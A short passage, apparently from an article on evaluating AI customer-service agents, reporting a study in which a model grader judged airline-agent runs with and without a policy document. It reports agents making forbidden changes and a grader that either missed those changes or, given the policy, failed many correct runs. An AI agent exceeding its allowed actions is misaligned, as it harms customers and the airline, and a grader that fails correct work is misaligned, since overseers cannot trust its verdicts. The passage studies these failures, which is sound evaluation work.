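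A model grader can't be relied on to decide whether a run passes. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, GPT-5.6 Sol graded 120 runs both with and without the policy document. Without it, the model passed 6 of the 11 runs in which the agent had made a forbidden change, and failed 11 of the 55 runs that people had judged correct in every respect. With the document, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but failed 40 of the 55 correct runs.

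The airline can also report the customer's outcome alongside the official result, much as Shu and colleagues separate user-side from system-side success. If many runs comply with the policy but leave customers without the flight they wanted, the airline may want to reconsider the rule instead of replacing the agents.
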